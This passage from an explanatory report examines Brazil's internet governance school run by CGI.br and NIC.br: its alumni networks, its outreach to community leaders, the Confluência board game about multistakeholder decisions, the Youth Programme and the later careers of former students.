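About 350 people had taken the intensive course by the end of 2025, if each of the ten classes had its usual 35 students. That is a small group in a country of more than 200 million, so the school's wider influence depends on what students do after the course. In its slides, CGI.br lists the objectives as training people, encouraging knowledge and debate, and building networks across sectors and disciplines.

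### From one week to a network

A civil servant, a network engineer and a campaigner who spend a week in the same hotel may know each other well enough to call later. When a bill on platforms comes up, the civil servant knows whom to ask about its technical effects, and the campaigner knows someone in government who may listen. Participants can also teach colleagues when they return to their organisations, and the school selects applicants partly for their ability to pass on what they learn.

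Comments in the slides show that students made contacts. One participant wrote that the residential format had led to connections that would not have happened otherwise, and another called the chance to build networks a high point. The comments were hand-picked, and they do not show whether the contacts lasted.

Some evidence from Olga Cavalli's Latin American school suggests that ties between students can last. According to NIC.br's *Relatório FIB 10* (2020), the report on a workshop about teaching internet governance, Cavalli described an unplanned network among the school's fellows, within and between yearly classes, that had led to research, funding and jobs. Cavalli has an interest in the school's success, and the report gives no figures. Still, such a network should form more easily at the Brazilian school, because its students mostly deal with the same country's laws and institutions.

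Some former students return to EGI to mark applications, and at least one has returned as a speaker. In May 2025, former students of the intensive course held their second meeting at the Brazilian Internet Forum in Salvador. NIC.br gives no attendance figure or agenda for the meeting. The forum drew about 1,000 people, so former students could also meet others in the field on the same trip.

### Reaching people the course misses

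One participant's comment in the slides included a complaint that the students and teachers were not diverse enough. The participant asked the school to recruit people from rural, Indigenous and quilombola communities (quilombolas are descended from communities founded by escaped slaves), and suggested Indigenous teachers, leaders of rural and quilombola associations, and business people.

The diversity stage of selection partly addresses this complaint, but it can only balance the people who apply. A community leader who has never heard of internet governance is unlikely to see the notice. NIC.br does not break down the 2025 class by race, region or sector in its annual report, so it is unclear how far the complaint still applies.

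In Belo Horizonte, the school tried going to the community leaders instead, by supporting a project that IRIS, an independent research centre on the internet and society, ran with eight leaders from the city and its surroundings. They included a quilombola leader, a leader of Indigenous people living in cities and a member of the homeless workers' movement. *Tecnologias do quintal de casa* (Pereira, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes four monthly meetings between November 2024 and February 2025, which IRIS and EGI planned together.

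Internet governance came last, at the fourth meeting, when CGI.br's representatives explained who controls the internet and what the committee does. At the first meeting, the group watched a boy's video of his quilombo and discussed which of the objects in it were technology. The leaders counted drums, basketry and the making of ritual bead necklaces, because each depends on skills that people hand down. At the second, the group played a board game about the companies that supply internet connections and discussed how communities could build their own infrastructure. The third was about preserving memories and using technology to report abuses.

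The leaders also had experience to offer the school. Cândido Júnior of the homeless workers' movement described a community Wi-Fi network that the movement had set up in Belo Horizonte, and Contrate Quem Luta ("hire those who struggle"), a website it had built in São Paulo for members to advertise their services. The website is a working alternative to the commercial apps that the school has criticised in its teaching on platforms and labour.

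A short course for community leaders followed, in March 2025 according to Pereira and colleagues or in April according to NIC.br. IRIS's *Networked knowledges* also lists workshops on drafting proposals for the Brazilian Internet Forum as part of the project. These offer a practical way into the policy community, but the forum accepted only 27 of 196 proposals in 2025. It is unknown whether any of the leaders has won a place.

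### Journalists, researchers and schools

Other projects teach people who can pass on what they learn through their work. The science journalism course with Labjor covered power relations and how people construct narratives online. A science journalist who understands these subjects can explain them to far more people than the school could teach directly.

In September 2025 EGI announced a research group with Unilab, a federal university that takes many students from Portuguese-speaking African countries. The group will study internet governance and share experience between those countries and Brazil. It could extend the school's network beyond Brazil while still working in Portuguese, but NIC.br has so far reported nothing beyond the announcement.

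The secondary-school project could reach the most people. In a 2022–2023 pilot, EGI produced material for teachers on internet governance and young people's use of the internet. It gives priority to state schools, and in 2025 it prepared a publication so that other schools could reuse the lessons. A teacher can repeat a good lesson every year at almost no cost to EGI, though the project will achieve little if teachers have no time for it in the curriculum. In November 2025, EGI also hosted 25 students from a state school in eastern São Paulo, who toured a small data centre and took part in a simulation of CGI.br.

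### Confluência, a game about compromise

The school's most original teaching tool is Confluência, a board game about multistakeholder decisions. EGI developed it during 2024, finalised it in 2025 and held the first facilitator workshop that December. Four to ten players represent organisations from government, business, civil society and academia. According to the rules in NIC.br's *Confluência*, a game lasts five to ten rounds, and five rounds take two to three hours.

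The game simulates the conflict between private and shared interests. Each player draws a secret goal, such as gaining influence over the committee or accumulating money. Together, the players must also keep the internet from collapsing, which can happen in two ways:

- crises fill up one of six policy areas, such as cybercrime, democracy or human rights
- overall regulation becomes as strict or as lenient as the scale allows

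In either case everyone loses, including players who have met their secret goals.

At the start of a round, each player takes two actions, such as paying for research, media coverage or lobbying. Lobbying puts the player's piece on a vacant seat in a 21-seat committee modelled on CGI.br. The players then choose whether the committee will discuss a proposed regulation or the crisis or infrastructure project on the other card. If they cannot agree in five minutes, they vote, with one vote for each seat they hold.

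Players must reach a decision by consensus, again within five minutes. If they fail, a crisis takes effect or a project stalls. If the subject is a regulation, a player can spend influence to form a working group and make a new proposal. When players spend their time on regulation, any crisis on the table takes effect. In the rulebook's example, an unresolved crisis adds four crisis points to human rights and three to the economy, and reduces the government's popularity and civil society's influence.

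Players score each regulated area from −3 (very lenient) to +3 (very strict). At the end of each round they add up the scores, subtract one if any area is unregulated, and move the overall marker by the total. If one area is at +3, one at +2 and one at −2, and the other three have no rules, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the marker moves two spaces towards strictness. As the rules are written, the same scores would move it two more spaces in the next round, so players need to offset strict rules in one area with lenient ones in another. Leaving every area unregulated is also risky, because the marker then moves one space towards leniency every round.

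The sectors prefer different points on this scale. Strict regulation tends to bring fewer crises but less innovation, and to give more resources to government and civil society. Lenient regulation brings more crises and more innovation, and tends to favour business and academia.

The game should be good at teaching why consensus is slow, since every player has reasons both to hold out and to give way. It also shows the role of money more openly than NIC.br's press notices do, because players can buy influence over the committee. But the game assumes the merits of the multistakeholder model. Under its rules, the government cannot regulate alone, even in an emergency, and moderate regulation is always safer than either extreme. Players who doubt these assumptions cannot test them by playing, though a good facilitator could raise them in the discussion that NIC.br recommends afterwards.

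None of the six policy areas is about AI. But the glossary defines deepfakes (realistic fake media made with AI), so at least one card probably mentions them.

### The Youth Programme is separate

The school is easy to confuse with CGI.br's Youth Programme because the same department runs both and they trained almost the same number of people in 2025. NIC.br counts 148 for the school and 150 for the Youth Programme. If the intensive class was its usual size, about three-quarters of the school's 148 studied online, without the week together that is supposed to build the network.

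In 2025 the Youth Programme chose 150 young people and divided them into five online study groups, each with a facilitator. It then paid for 25 of them to attend the forum in Salvador. It also paid for places among them at events abroad, with ten at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Norway, ten at the Latin American forum in Argentina and five at a forum for Portuguese-speaking countries in Mozambique. The intensive course, by contrast, has no upper age limit and gives every student the residential week.

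*Formação juvenil em governança da internet*, by Sousa and Cunha, who took part in the 2026 edition, describes online debates, quizzes and short writing tasks between January and March. In one exercise, participants had a minute to propose three themes for an imaginary governance forum, and AI was among the suggestions. Discussion posts covered the regulation of AI, manipulated content and algorithmic racism, meaning the tendency of automated systems to reproduce racial inequality. These posts are more direct evidence of young people working on AI policy than anything known about the intensive course's students.

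### What former students have done

Fernanda Rosa, who took the intensive course in 2016, is the clearest case of a former student who credits the school. By 2021 Rosa was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and had helped found a Brazilian research network on internet governance. In CGI.br's *Seminário Internacional de Governança da Internet* (2021), the transcript of a session Rosa moderated for the school, Rosa said that knowledge gained through EGI, NIC.br and CGI.br had shaped Rosa's research on internet exchange points, where separate networks connect to pass traffic to one another. In September 2021, EGI invited Rosa back for a panel with Carlos A. Afonso, one of the course's early teachers.

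Rosa was grateful but also critical. At the March seminar, Rosa pointed out that only 14% of CGI.br's members were women and asked whether the committee had any Black or trans members. Rosa also criticised a 2020 federal decree that called for AI in at least 12 public services, arguing that it put the technology before the public interest. So a former student raised a question of AI policy at one of the school's own events three years before the course in Mossoró.

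Two other former students are also researchers. Marcos Medeiros, a professor of public administration at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, spoke at the 2020 workshop and argued for teaching internet governance in university classrooms. INTRIG reported at the time that Raphael Vicente Rosa attended the 2018 course. None of the three has a documented career in AI policy or a documented seat on CGI.br. Researchers are probably overrepresented here because they publish biographies and speak at recorded events, while an official who used the course to improve a regulation might leave no public record of it.

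Similarly, Paloma Rocillo took part in the Youth Programme in 2019 and was a researcher at IRIS when proposing a forum session in which young people questioned counsellors, according to NIC.br's *Jovens perguntam Conselheiros respondem*. By 2025 Rocillo was one of the two directors of IRIS, the school's partner in Belo Horizonte. The programmes' former participants and partners clearly overlap. This could be because CGI.br is helping to form a policy community, or because that community is small.

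### Would they have done it anyway?

These careers do not show how much difference the course made. EGI favours applicants who already work with a relevant organisation and can spread knowledge, so it chooses people who are likely to become influential whether or not they attend. Medeiros finished a doctorate on cloud computing in 2014, the year the first class met. Fernanda Rosa also did research at NIC.br's offices, and it is impossible to separate the influence of her time there from that of the week-long course she took in 2016.

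The course questionnaires cannot show what the school adds to Brazil's policy community, because only students fill them in, before they go home. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. With so many applicants for each place, these two groups are probably much alike. If, several years later, those admitted had more contacts in other sectors than those rejected, or took part in more public consultations, much of the difference would be due to the course.

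EGI should already have the applicants' marks and contact details, which are most of what it needs to start. It would have to combine data from several years, since one class is too small, and allow for the diversity stage. It would also have to persuade rejected applicants to answer a survey, which may be the hardest part.
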